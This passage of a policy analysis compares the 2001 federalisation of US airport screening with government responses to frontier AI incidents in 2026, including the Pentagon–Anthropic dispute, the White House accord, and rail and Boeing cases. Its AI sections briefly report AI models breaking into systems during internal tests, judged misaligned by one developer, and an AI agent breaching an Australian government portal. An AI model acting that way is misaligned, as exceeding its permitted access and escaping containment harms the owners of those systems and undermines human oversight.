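The courts split over the two designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation and blocked the wider bans. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which did not suggest a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly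 and cause a military operation to fail, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The government punished Anthropic in March for restricting its models too much and in June for not restricting them enough. The two positions are compatible if officials wanted to control who uses the models and for what. They are harder to reconcile with the usual argument for public provision, which is that contractors are tempted to cut quality. In the Pentagon dispute, the company wanted to keep safeguards that the government, its customer, asked it to remove.

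### Congress before and after the election

By September three senators were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks from AI: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also have let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

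Congress had faced a similar question in October 2001, when it had to decide who should employ airport screeners, and settled it within weeks. The Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety stalled in 2026. Cruz had already cancelled a committee vote before the August recess to focus on child safety, and on 29 September he and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the midterm elections on 3 November. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said any vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the new Congress.

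On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have given the government 45 days of access to a model before its release. Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate never voted on the bill, so the failed request is weak evidence of how much support it had. Senators often use such requests to make an opponent object in public. Warner promised to keep trying, but a month after the election Congress had not passed a law on pre-release review.

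### The White House accord

Also on 29 September, Trump and the developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

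The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would break a public promise but face no penalty. It moves faster than the states, since Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028. But developers will hire their own auditors, which creates the same risk of leniency as in Illinois. The companies also have to choose auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may first have to work out what to check.

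The accord is stronger than it looks for two reasons. Developers saw in June that the Commerce Department could shut down a product within hours, and Kessler had told them through Congress that it might do so again. The promise is also public and has a date, so legislators and journalists can check whether it is kept. But both kinds of pressure depend on the administration's attention. ATSA, by contrast, put TSA's deadlines in law, so TSA needed Congress to extend them.

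### Britain and Australia

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a dedicated British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

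Australia had the clearest grievance because an American company's AI agent had breached one of its government portals, and the government did not find out for about three months. By November, the Australian government was planning tighter rules for AI. Australia has no frontier developer to take over or inspect, so it can set conditions for selling models there but has little control over how a company in San Francisco tests them.

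### Compared with the 69 days of 2001

The 2001 airport security law was enacted 69 days after the September 11 attacks. The AI incidents have no single starting date, but OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in was in the news by 22 July. Sixty-nine days after that, on 29 September, Cruz blocked Warner's bill and Trump signed the accord.

| | Airport security, 2001 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
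|---|---|---|
| Shock | Attacks on one morning that killed nearly 3,000 people | A jailbreak and a series of break-ins, disclosed over several months |
| Fastest federal action | The FAA banned knives of every length within days | The Commerce Department restricted two models three days after their release |
| Senate | Passed a bill 100 to 0 | Held no vote; one objection stopped Warner's bill |
| Position after 69 days | A statute | A voluntary accord |
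| Who does the work | Federal employees, except at five airports | Developers and the auditors they hire |

The June order resembles the FAA's knife ban more than it resembles ATSA. In both cases an agency used powers it already had, or thought it had, to change a rule quickly while private companies kept doing the work.

### Why Congress passed no law

The simplest explanation is that the AI break-ins killed nobody. They were weak examples of what Birkland calls focusing events, because they caused limited harm and the companies disclosed them one at a time, often long after they happened. Aviation offers a rough comparison. The crash of TWA flight 800 killed 230 people and led to the unfinished certification rule. The attacks of 2001 killed more than ten times as many, and Congress created a new agency. Two cases cannot establish a threshold, but they suggest that a breach with minor direct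 effects is unlikely to lead to much legislation.

People also disagreed about what had failed. Much of the press said OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject that description, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate them, and the models then did what they had been told to do. On this view, the remedy is better containment. Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned, which suggests changing how companies train models. The draft Senate bill's power to block releases would not have directly addressed either problem, because these break-ins happened during internal tests. Even so, Congress may be able to legislate without agreement on the cause. In 2001 it blamed private screeners for the 9/11 attacks and legislated, even though the FAA's own rules had allowed short knives on board.

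Presidential opposition is hard to weigh because Congress never sent Trump a bill to sign or veto. His administration had promised a hands-off policy and cancelled the previous government's AI export rule in 2025, and Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But two leading Republicans were negotiating the Senate bill. In 2001, Bush opposed a federal screening workforce but signed the law creating it after Congress agreed on it. A president's reluctance probably matters most when Congress is divided.

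State AI laws were a complication that Congress did not face in 2001, when no state ran a rival system of airport screening. The Senate draft would have overridden these laws, so supporters of the rules in California, New York or Illinois had to decide whether the federal version was worth losing them. Disagreement over this could easily defeat a bill, though in Stan's account the September talks centred on the dispute over testing.

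Industry had a voice in the negotiations. One of Reuters' four sources for the draft's terms was a lobbyist taking part in them. The largest developers supported some legislation. Anthropic called for a statutory power to block unsafe models, and OpenAI proposed a federal law. Their influence is therefore more likely to affect what a law contains, as it did when New York dropped its audit requirement, than whether Congress passes one. The airlines also put up little resistance to federal screening in 2001, but they had already secured their rescue law.

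The executive branch could also do more by itself in 2026 than in 2001. It needed Congress in 2001 because hiring tens of thousands of screeners required a statute and a great deal of money, whereas in 2026 it stopped two AI models with one letter. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that the lack of a legal framework drives the government to improvise with export controls and supply-chain designations. Improvising may also prolong the lack of a framework, because as long as these measures seem to work, the administration has less reason to ask for a law and Congress has less reason to hurry.

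## Whether federal screening worked better, and how private screening came back

No public evidence shows that federal screeners find more weapons than contractors under the same federal rules. The federal takeover brought better pay, longer training and far lower turnover, but undercover testers still got weapons past the new screeners. About 20 of more than 400 American airports now use private screeners. A long shutdown in early 2026 gave supporters of private screening a new argument.

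### What undercover testers got past federal screeners

In 2015 undercover testers got banned weapons or simulated explosives past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to The Washington Times (2015). The testers worked for John Roth, inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which had absorbed TSA in 2003. The official results are secret. In *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, Roth (2015) described them to a Senate subcommittee only as "disappointing and troubling".

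Department officials played down the result by implying that the testers were experts at evading security. According to Naylor's (2015) NPR report, Roth answered that they were auditors with no special training who had hidden the items in various ways. If so, a trained attacker would probably have done at least as well.

Roth blamed equipment and TSA's procedures as well as human error, so the figure reflects the whole checkpoint, not just its staff. If a scanner misses a hidden object, even an excellent screener may let the passenger through.

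Between 2004 and mid-2016 the inspector general's office completed eight undercover audits of passenger and baggage screening, according to *Frustrated Travelers* (Roth 2016). In 2011 auditors found significant weaknesses in the body scanners of the time. In 2014 they found that TSA had not improved the screening of checked bags since 2009, despite spending more than $550 million on it. ABC News reported in November 2017 that screeners had failed around 80 percent of the tests in a later round. If that figure and the press figure for 2015 are both right, detection rose from about 4 percent to about 20 percent, but neither figure is official and the tests may have differed.

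These results don't show that federal screeners were almost five times as likely to miss a weapon as private screeners, who missed 13 percent of test objects in 1978 and about 20 percent in 1987, because the tests measured different things. In the earlier tests, FAA agents hid objects in carry-on bags, and the screener had to recognize them on an X-ray image. Roth's auditors varied how they hid things and tested the whole checkpoint, including the software that interprets body scans. The mix of test objects also affects the miss rate, as the FAA's own figures for 1999 had shown.

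Determining whether the takeover improved detection would require results from the same test run before and after it, and no such pair of results is public.

Counts of confiscated items don't show whether federal screening worked better either. In *Why Do Europeans Fly Safer?*, the political scientists Hainmüller and Lemnitzer (2003) repeat TSA's statement that its screeners intercepted more than 4.8 million dangerous items between February 2002 and March 2003, but add that passengers could legally have carried most of these before the attacks. Guns were already banned, and TSA found 1,101 of them, or roughly 1,000 a year, compared with 1,570 in 1999. However, fewer people were flying, and fewer may have dared to bring a gun.

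### Federal and private screeners compared

The first direct comparison came from the five pilot airports, which included San Francisco and Kansas City. TSA hired BearingPoint, a consulting firm, to compare them with similar federal airports on security, cost and passenger satisfaction. BearingPoint reported in April 2004 that none of the five performed below the federal average on security and that their costs did not differ significantly from those of the federal airports. That month Clark Kent Ervin, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, told Congress that private and federal screeners performed about the same and that both performed poorly.

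The five airports that volunteered are a small and unrepresentative sample. GAO also found in 2004 that TSA controlled the contractors so closely that they had little chance to try anything new. The pilot was therefore a poor test of what companies might achieve with more freedom, but a better test of whether it matters who employs the screeners, because so much else stayed the same.

Leaked results from TSA tests in 2006 look much more favourable to contractors. According to USA Today, private screeners in San Francisco missed about 20 percent of simulated bombs and bomb parts, while federal screeners missed about 60 percent at Chicago O'Hare and 75 percent in Los Angeles. San Francisco also tested its screeners far more often, which may explain the gap better than who employed them.

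San Francisco's earlier results are suspect for another reason. In 2006 the inspector general found that TSA officials at the airport and staff of its screening contractor, Covenant, had watched for undercover testers and warned the screeners. This happened between August 2003 and May 2004, which overlaps with BearingPoint's study. Both the contractor and the TSA officials had an interest in good scores, and federal supervision did not prevent the cheating.

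GAO compared airports with private screeners to those with federal screeners again in 2012, using four of TSA's performance measures. One was how often screeners noticed fake weapons that software adds to X-ray images. The airports with private screeners did somewhat better on some measures and somewhat worse on others. GAO could not attribute the differences to who employed the screeners, because airports also differ in other ways.

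Roth's 2015 tests covered eight airports, some of them with private screeners, and he reported that the results were "consistent across every airport". The comparison has the advantage that outsiders ran it and neither TSA nor the contractors chose the tests. But 70 attempts at eight airports is only about nine at each. If two of the eight had private screeners who really found 15 percent of the items, while federal screeners found 4 percent, the private screeners would on average have found about three items in 18 attempts, and federal screeners would have found about one in the same number. A gap that small could easily be luck, so a test that nearly all screeners fail is not much use for ranking them.

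The cost comparisons have been just as disputed. In 2008 TSA estimated that screening at airports with private screeners cost about 17 percent more than federal screening. GAO objected that the estimate left out some of the government's costs as an employer, such as workers' compensation and part of its retirement benefits. TSA revised its method and in 2011 put the difference at 3 percent.

### What Europe did differently

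Hainmüller and Lemnitzer asked why European airports seemed safer than American ones before the attacks. They compared turnover, pay and training, which all affect detection, because countries did not publish comparable detection rates.

American screeners started far behind on turnover, pay and training. Annual turnover was 126 percent at large US airports, 11 percent in Germany and below 4 percent in Belgium. Adjusted for prices, screeners earned $5.15 an hour in the United States, $12 in Germany and $14 to $15 in Belgium. German screeners had to complete 120 hours of classroom training, about ten times the American requirement. Belgian screeners had also found twice as many dangerous objects as American ones in a joint test with the FAA.

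Hainmüller and Lemnitzer attribute the gap to who was responsible. An airline that spends more on screening has to charge more or keep passengers waiting longer. Passengers can't see how good the screening is, so most of them buy the cheaper ticket. After an attack they avoid flying altogether instead of avoiding the airline that was attacked. As evidence, the two scholars note that American Airlines extended its lead in passenger traffic after September 2001 while US Airways, which the hijackers had not touched, lost ground. (American had also taken over a large competitor, TWA, that year, which weakens the example.)

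Suppose better screening costs $2 per passenger, and each passenger would value it at $3 if they could see it. If only one airline pays for it and raises its fare by $2, that airline loses customers to the others. If the government charges every passenger $2 and buys the screening itself, no airline loses business to another and each passenger is $1 better off.

A 1980 law made airport security in Germany a government responsibility. The German states ran it and bore most of the cost, and most screeners were federal border guards. As air travel grew, the states wanted to reduce this burden. Germany introduced a security fee in 1990 and made it legally possible to contract out screening in 1992. The first private screeners started work in 1995.

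German contractors worked under much tighter rules than American ones had. The authorities certified the companies, licensed each screener and wrote minimum pay and benefits into the terms of the bid. Contracts ran for years, so losing one was a serious punishment. Federal border guards stayed at the checkpoints to supervise. Private screening under public responsibility is now normal in Europe. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says more than 80 percent of commercial airports there use it.

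Their explanation predicts that changing the employer should matter less than changing who is responsible and who pays.

| Arrangement | Responsible | Main source of money | Employer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US before the attacks | Airlines | Airlines | Mostly contractors | Turnover of 126 percent at large airports |
| Germany, 1980 to 1995 | Government | German states, with a fee from 1990 | Government | No published detection rates |
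| Germany after 1995 | Government | Security fee | Increasingly contractors | Turnover of 11 percent in 1998–99; half the items missed in a 2014 test at Frankfurt |
| Most US airports since 2002 | TSA | Taxes and a passenger fee | Government | Reported 67 failures in 70 tests in 2015 |
| US airports with private screeners | TSA | Taxes and a passenger fee | Contractors | Results consistent with federal airports in 2015 |

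The last two rows support the prediction, because only the employer differs and the results look similar. An episode that Hainmüller and Lemnitzer cite as a sign of TSA's tougher attitude also supports it. In the first months after TSA took charge in February 2002, it evacuated terminals at 124 airports and called back 631 flights because guns, knives or other weapons had passed a checkpoint. Most of the screeners were still the old contract staff, so federal responsibility seems to have changed how officials reacted to mistakes before most of the screeners were replaced.

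The evidence for the rest of the theory is weaker. In 2001 Congress changed the responsible body, the source of the money, the employer and the standards at nearly the same time, so we cannot separate their effects in the American case. The FAA's unfinished certification rule might have raised pay and training while leaving the airlines responsible. The turnover figures also overlap more than the averages suggest. For France, Britain and the Netherlands, the two scholars could establish only that turnover was below 50 percent, which was also true of Honolulu and Reagan National. French screeners earned only $5.80 an hour, but they also received health cover, holidays and an extra month's pay, which American screeners usually did not. National labour law may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of airport policy.

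Later tests in Germany reflected poorly on the European model. At Frankfurt, testers got forbidden items through in 45 of 123 attempts in early 2006, according to AviationPros' *German Airport Security Faulty?*. European Commission inspectors succeeded half the time in 2014 and blamed a contractor's poorly trained staff in a leaked report, according to The Local's *Security tests find holes at Frankfurt airport* (2014). At Cologne, screeners missed 6 of 12 items in a secret test and 9 of 12 when forewarned, DW reported. These samples are too small to conclude that the warning made screeners worse, but it evidently did not help much.

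In May 2015 the European Commission began legal proceedings against Germany for checking its airports too little. According to The Local, the interior ministry admitted that it had not carried out quality controls as often or as fully as necessary.

Hainmüller and Lemnitzer had written that public responsibility was necessary for good security but not sufficient. These failures are consistent with that claim, but they weaken the description of German supervision as very aggressive. A contractor that nobody tests can cut quality whether it reports to an airline or a ministry.

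They also concluded that America must never privatize airport security again, which goes further than their evidence. The American system they condemned put airlines in charge. Private screeners under TSA are closer to the German system they praised, though they distrusted any growing use of for-profit companies.

### TSA as operator and regulator

TSA writes the screening rules, employs most of the screeners, tests them and decides which airports may use a private competitor instead. The FAA could fine an airline when a screener missed a gun, but TSA would achieve nothing by fining itself.

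Roth described a culture at TSA that "resisted oversight", and said his office had reported some problems for years without the agency admitting that it needed to correct them. Finding fault is an inspector general's job, but Roth gave specific examples. When his office criticized how TSA chose passengers for PreCheck, its lighter form of screening, the agency at first rejected most of the 17 recommendations. Under TSA's rules, a felon who had belonged to a domestic terrorist group had received the lighter screening. TSA also spent about $878 million between 2007 and 2012 on officers who watched passengers for signs of stress or deception, and could not show that the program was cost-effective. GAO looked at more than 400 studies and concluded that these signs might not identify dangerous people.

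TSA has to regulate itself, and perhaps the clearest sign of its leniency is its estimate that contractors cost 17 percent more. The omissions it had to correct made its own workforce look cheaper than its competitors. But an agency can be slow or self-serving in its judgments without running the service. The FAA employed no screeners, yet it was slow to regulate them and too close to the companies it regulated. A former chief trial lawyer of the FAA, whom Hainmüller and Lemnitzer quote, said it commonly let airlines negotiate fines down to as little as ten cents on the dollar.

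Defenders of a single agency can point to improvements. TSA applies one training standard and one pay system across the country. The American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), the union for TSA officers, reports that annual attrition fell from 17.1 percent in 2022 to 8.6 percent in 2024, after a pay rise in 2023. Even the 2022 rate is a small fraction of turnover at large airports before the attacks.

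A federal agency can also turn intelligence into new rules for every airport at once, as TSA did when it limited liquids after police broke up a plot against transatlantic flights in 2006. Roth agreed that intelligence had foiled plots that checkpoints could not detect, but added that 17 of the 19 September 11 hijackers had been unknown to the intelligence services, so every passenger still needed some screening.

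Splitting the roles also creates gaps. For example, airports check their workers' backgrounds and TSA oversees them. Roth's auditors found that TSA's inspectors might look at as few as 1 percent of the applications at large airports, and generally saw photocopies. An agency that runs checkpoints also learns what the work involves, which should help it supervise contractors. *Efficiency versus security in the transportation security agency (TSA's) public-private partnership program* lists unequal information among the drawbacks of private screening.

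The events of 2015 suggest that outside testing can do some of a separate regulator's job. Within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results, the homeland security secretary summoned TSA's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the failures. Roth said that changes to leadership, training and policy followed. He had the advantage of reporting to Congress as well as to the department, and a government body testing AI models against its own standards would need the same arrangement.

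### Why few airports left the federal system

When the opt-out opened in November 2004, many people expected more airports to use it. An airport trade association had told the Congressional Research Service that 20 to 30 airports would probably seek private screeners, and that 50 to 100 might if TSA or Congress met their concerns. An undated fact sheet, TSA's *Screening Partnership Program*, listed 22 participants. The program now has 20, and Tina Won Sherman, a director at GAO, told NPR (2026) that it plateaued years ago.

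Most participating airports are small, but San Francisco, which handled 54.5 million passengers in 2025, has used screening contractors since the pilot. Punta Gorda in Florida, with about 2.3 million passengers, also participates, according to Airport Improvement's *How Privatized Screening is Reshaping Security at Select U.S. Airports* (2026).

An airport has little to gain financially from opting out, because TSA pays for the screening either way. TSA also chooses the contractor and manages the contract. In 2004, five airport directors told researchers that they were not interested in opting out, and three of them considered the option too restrictive because TSA would keep control.

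TSA made the option harder to use as well. In January 2011 its administrator, John Pistole, refused to expand the program unless an airport could show a clear and substantial advantage. He regarded security as an inherently governmental function. Congress countered with a law in 2012, and a 2018 act now directs TSA to approve an application if doing so would not compromise security or harm the cost efficiency or effectiveness of screening. TSA still judges whether an application meets that test, although each approval means giving up part of its own workforce.

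### Shutdowns revive the argument

Federal screeners go unpaid when Congress fails to fund the Department of Homeland Security, as happened in late 2025 and again during the department's partial shutdown from 14 February to 30 April 2026. Many stayed at home, and passengers at some airports queued for hours, according to Aviation Week's *TSA Pushes Airports To Opt In To Privatized Security Screening*. Avi-Go reported that up to half of the screeners were absent at some major airports and that around 1,100 left the agency.

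Airports with contractors could keep paying their screeners, and San Francisco avoided the longest queues. But the head of Dallas Fort Worth, one of the largest airports with federal screeners, told Congress that it had not had long waits either, according to *What to know about TSA Gold+* (Ramirez Uribe, 2026).

The shutdowns exposed a real weakness of public provision, which is that the government does not reliably pay its screeners. This has no bearing on how well they find weapons, and Congress could fix it without hiring contractors by guaranteeing screeners' pay during a shutdown. In *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), the large airlines' association asked for a permanent solution to shutdowns, which it called disastrous for travellers and TSA. It noted that TSA had screened a record 3.1 million people on 30 November 2025.

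The push for private screening began before the 2026 shutdown. In March 2025, the Republican senators Mike Lee and Tommy Tuberville introduced a bill to abolish TSA and move screening to private companies under a smaller oversight office. Congress has not passed it. TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, told a House subcommittee that "nothing is off the table", and the agency then asked companies for ideas, according to Biometric Update's *TSA seeks private sector partners to transform airport screening*.

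For the 2027 fiscal year, TSA requested $477 million to extend private screening to all airports in its two smallest categories. By the union's count, 220 of about 440 commercial airports would then have private screening. TSA expected to cut more than 4,000 federal posts and save $52 million, or less than $13,000 per post. Contractors have to match federal pay, so the saving would have to come from elsewhere, such as overheads or scheduling. TSA's earlier cost estimates changed by far more than that after GAO questioned what they left out. Sheldon Jacobson, a professor who studies aviation security, calls the saving "a wait and see".

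The plan would also change who decides. Under ATSA, each airport chooses whether to apply, and two decades of experience suggest that most do not want to.

### The rise and fall of Gold+

In May 2026 TSA launched Gold+, a more ambitious version of its private screening program, and presented it as an update, according to NPR's *TSA's new 'Gold+' program looks to increase private security screening at airports* (2026). Contractors in the existing program must use equipment that TSA provides. Under Gold+ they would also have installed and maintained new screening technology, while TSA continued to set the standards. Supporters expected companies to buy better machines faster than the government could.

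That would have given contractors more room to innovate, which the 2004 pilot never tested. It would also have given them more decisions in which quality and cost conflict. TSA had not explained in detail how it would check that they met the standards.

AFGE opposed the plan from the start. The union argues that contracts usually go to the lowest bidder, that companies will not match TSA's pay and benefits, and that the firms that failed in 2001 are back under new names. The law requires companies to match TSA's pay and benefits, so the second objection is about enforcement. The union quotes a former private screener who said a company paid less than its contract required and kept the difference. This single anonymous account is weak evidence, but TSA would have to be able to catch the kind of breach it describes.

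Supporters of private screening reply that the system before the attacks is the wrong comparison, because TSA and its rules did not exist then. Jeff Price, another aviation security specialist, blames the old system's weakness on "a policy failure," because federal standards were inadequate. But he says it is too early to judge extending private screening to more than 200 airports.

Tampa and Charleston joined Gold+ to explore it, and Des Moines showed interest. On 24 August, Tampa announced after a review that it would keep federal screeners. Hours later, TSA dropped Gold+ before any airport had switched (Vasile 2026, *TSA Scraps ‘Gold+’*). AFGE had sued TSA that month for records of how it designed the program.

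TSA's new administrator, David Cummins, promised an "evolved" Screening Partnership Program in its place, but the August announcement did not explain how it would differ. Cummins had told senators at his July confirmation hearing that he would protect and support frontline officers, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. Democrats and the union were already objecting to any expansion of private screening.

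In November, AFGE's *TSA’s 25th Anniversary is Time to Renew Commitment to Federal Workers* (2026) said that after the attacks Congress turned to federal employees, "the one group it knew it could trust". But the House had preferred to allow contractors.

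## Other cases in which a state took back a delegated function

Four other shocks discredited delegated or self-regulated work, but only one ended with the government doing the work. That was the failure of Railtrack, the private company that owned Britain's railway tracks, and the transfer took almost 13 years. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, American officials took over one step of aircraft certification and later gave it back. Congress responded to the Enron accounting scandal by putting private auditors under a public inspector. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the power companies founded their own inspection body.

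| Function | Had the state done it before? | Shock | What moved into public hands | What stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running Britain's rail infrastructure | Yes, through British Rail | A derailment in 2000 and insolvency in 2001 | Tracks, signals and most stations, then maintenance | Track renewal, freight, the leasing of trains |
| Certifying Boeing's aircraft | Yes, and it remained legally responsible | Crashes in 2018 and 2019 | The final certificate for each aircraft, until 2026 | Design, manufacture and much of the certification work |
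| Overseeing company auditors | No, though it had the power to | Enron in 2001, WorldCom in 2002 | Standards, inspection and discipline | The audits themselves |
| Checking how nuclear plants operate | Yes, as the licensing authority | A partial meltdown in 1979 | Nothing new, but the regulator became stricter | The plants and a second set of inspectors |

These cases are well known because something changed afterwards, so they cannot show how often a shock leads to a takeover.

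### Railtrack and Network Rail

Dunleavy and colleagues' second example of re-governmentalization is Railtrack. The term fits Railtrack better than it fits airport screening, because the state had run the railway until the 1990s. The government sold Railtrack on the stock market in 1996, and contractors maintained its track.

In October 2000 a train derailed on a broken rail at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Railtrack could not easily tell where else the track was dangerous, because it had no register of the condition of its assets and had lost many experienced engineers at privatization, according to the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004). The company imposed speed limits across the country and replaced a great deal of track. About 88 percent of trains ran on time before the accident, and an average of 77 percent did afterward.

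The neglect behind Hatfield began before privatization, so it was not only a case of quality shading by a private company. British Rail had expected to replace about 500 miles of track a year. Alistair Darling, then transport secretary, told Parliament that the figure fell to about 300 in the run-up to privatization and to about 200 afterward, under the company the state had created (Hansard, 2003).

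Railtrack collapsed financially a year after Hatfield. The emergency work came on top of an upgrade of the West Coast main line, whose expected cost rose from £2.1 billion to about £8 billion. The government brought forward £1.5 billion of funding in April 2001, but by July the company's chairman was warning that things were far worse than he had thought. Stephen Byers, Darling's predecessor, said in a statement printed in Hansard (2001) that Railtrack had asked the government to cover all its costs plus a profit and to suspend regulation for four years. Byers refused on 5 October. Two days later the High Court put Railtrack into railway administration, a form of insolvency in which administrators keep the network running.

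The Conservative opposition said Railtrack was bust because the government had "decided to make it so". The claim has some merit, since subsidies made up about two thirds of the company's revenue and it could not survive without more. But the court found that Railtrack was, or was likely to become, unable to pay its debts, and Byers pointed out that it had paid shareholders another £88 million the same month.

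The network then moved from a private company to a public body in stages:

1. The government helped to set up Network Rail, a company with no shareholders that had to put any surplus back into the railway. Instead of shareholders it had 114 members representing different interests.
2. Network Rail bought Railtrack on 3 October 2002. The National Audit Office (2004), examining the accounts of the Strategic Rail Authority, a public funding body, put the price at £510 million with expenses. A grant from the authority covered £300 million of it. The collapse therefore dates from 2001 and the sale from 2002.
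3. In October 2003 Network Rail decided to take over maintenance from its contractors.
4. On 1 September 2014 Network Rail officially became part of the public sector.

Nobody else bid for Railtrack. Swiftrail, a group that considered bidding, said the government's stated preference for a company without shareholders had discouraged it. Railtrack's poor records also deterred potential bidders. Network Rail was nominally private at first, but the Strategic Rail Authority supported its borrowing and carried the risk that shareholders would normally bear.

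The maintenance decision looks more like an ordinary business judgment than a response to a crisis. Network Rail (2003) announced that it would end its contracts with seven companies and take on about 18,500 of their workers. Darling said the main reasons were cost and performance. The cost of the same work could differ by up to 60 percent between similar areas, and Network Rail hoped that more efficient working would contribute to savings of up to £300 million a year. Safety was probably a background concern too, since seven people had died in May 2002 when a train derailed at Potters Bar on points maintained by Jarvis, one of the contractors.

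Officials disagreed about what had been wrong with the contracts. The National Audit Office described them as fixed-price, which lets contractors profit by cutting quality. Darling described them as cost-plus, which gives contractors little reason to control costs, as in TSA's contract with Pearson. They may have been describing different years. In both accounts the buyer did not know what work it was paying for, so either kind of contract would have been hard to enforce.

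Network Rail had first taken over only three maintenance areas, and the Conservatives had supported this because it allowed a comparison with the contractors' work. Tim Collins, their spokesman, now complained that no private companies would be left to compare Network Rail with. Darling replied that it was already clear from the three areas how badly the contracting arrangement worked. Collins's objection was reasonable, because without a comparison nobody could tell whether later improvements came from the change of employer. Contractors kept the renewal work, such as installing new signals, which Network Rail thought suited competitive bidding.

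The early results were modest, with about 80 percent of trains running on time in 2003. The auditors expected spending in 2008–09 to remain 30 percent higher than before Hatfield, partly because Network Rail had inherited years of missed renewals. These figures are therefore weak evidence of whether Network Rail managed the railway better than its predecessor would have.

The final step in 2014 followed a change in European accounting rules, not a new failure. Statisticians decided that Network Rail was part of central government. Network Rail (2013) put the debt that would move onto the public books at around £30 billion and stressed that its structure would stay the same. Murphy (2015), in *Changes to Bank of England statistics following the reclassification of Network Rail*, reports that the statisticians also revised their figures back to April 2004. Under the new rules, the company had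 therefore been public for a decade. But ministers did gain real powers. McLoughlin (2014), in *Transport infrastructure*, told Parliament that as transport secretary he would appoint the company's future chairs and approve its executives' pay.

The present Labour government is extending public ownership to passenger train services, as it promised in its 2024 manifesto. By October 2026, six train operators had come into public ownership under a new law, and two more were due to follow within six months, according to Full Fact's *Has the government brought the railways into public ownership?* (2025). A bill before the House of Lords in November would merge Network Rail and 14 operators into one body, Great British Railways. Private companies still lease out the trains, and the Association of British Commuters complains in *The Railways Bill must secure public ownership of rolling stock* (2026)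 that the government has promised only to "consider" buying new ones.

The rail regulator's powers will shrink as the state's role grows. Today it can fine Network Rail for breaking its licence. According to the regulator's own briefing on the bill (ORR, 2025), it will not be able to fine Great British Railways and will have to refer many other concerns to the transport secretary, who will decide whether to act. A fine would only move public money from one account to another, much as it would if TSA fined itself. But the transport secretary will also be responsible for the railway's budget, and may not welcome a finding that would require more spending.

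### Boeing and the certificates it issued for the FAA

Aircraft certification is a delegated function in the strictest sense, because company employees legally act for the government. The FAA must approve each aircraft design and then certify that each new aircraft is safe to fly. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, it lets a unit inside Boeing do part of this work, using employees who represent the FAA while Boeing pays them.

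Two almost new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave it false readings. FAA officials did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of this software until after the first crash.

The FAA responded in 2019 by taking back the power to issue the final certificate for each new MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. Boeing kept its delegated unit. The failure had been in approving the MAX's dangerous design, but the FAA took back the final check, which confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design. An FAA inspector making that check could have passed either of the MAXs that crashed, just as a federal screener following the rules of September 2001 would have returned a short knife to a passenger.

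Congress dealt with design approval in December 2020, in a law that it passed as part of a year-end funding bill. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* and the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describe its main changes:

- The FAA has to approve the individual employees who act for it, and appoint safety advisers to work with them.
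- It is unlawful to put undue pressure on these employees or give them work unrelated to certification.
- Manufacturers must analyse the safety of design changes comprehensively.
- The law repealed two provisions from 2018 that had pushed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much as it could.

Those 2018 provisions became law in the same month as the first crash. Congress had been moving towards fuller delegation until the crashes reversed the direction of policy. The 2020 law tightened the state's control over the delegated system but kept it in place.

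Putting federal inspectors in charge of the last step did not guarantee quality. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing when the aircraft left the factory. The FAA had issued the final certificates for the MAX since 2019, so its own staff must have passed this aircraft. The agency then limited production to 38 MAX jets a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

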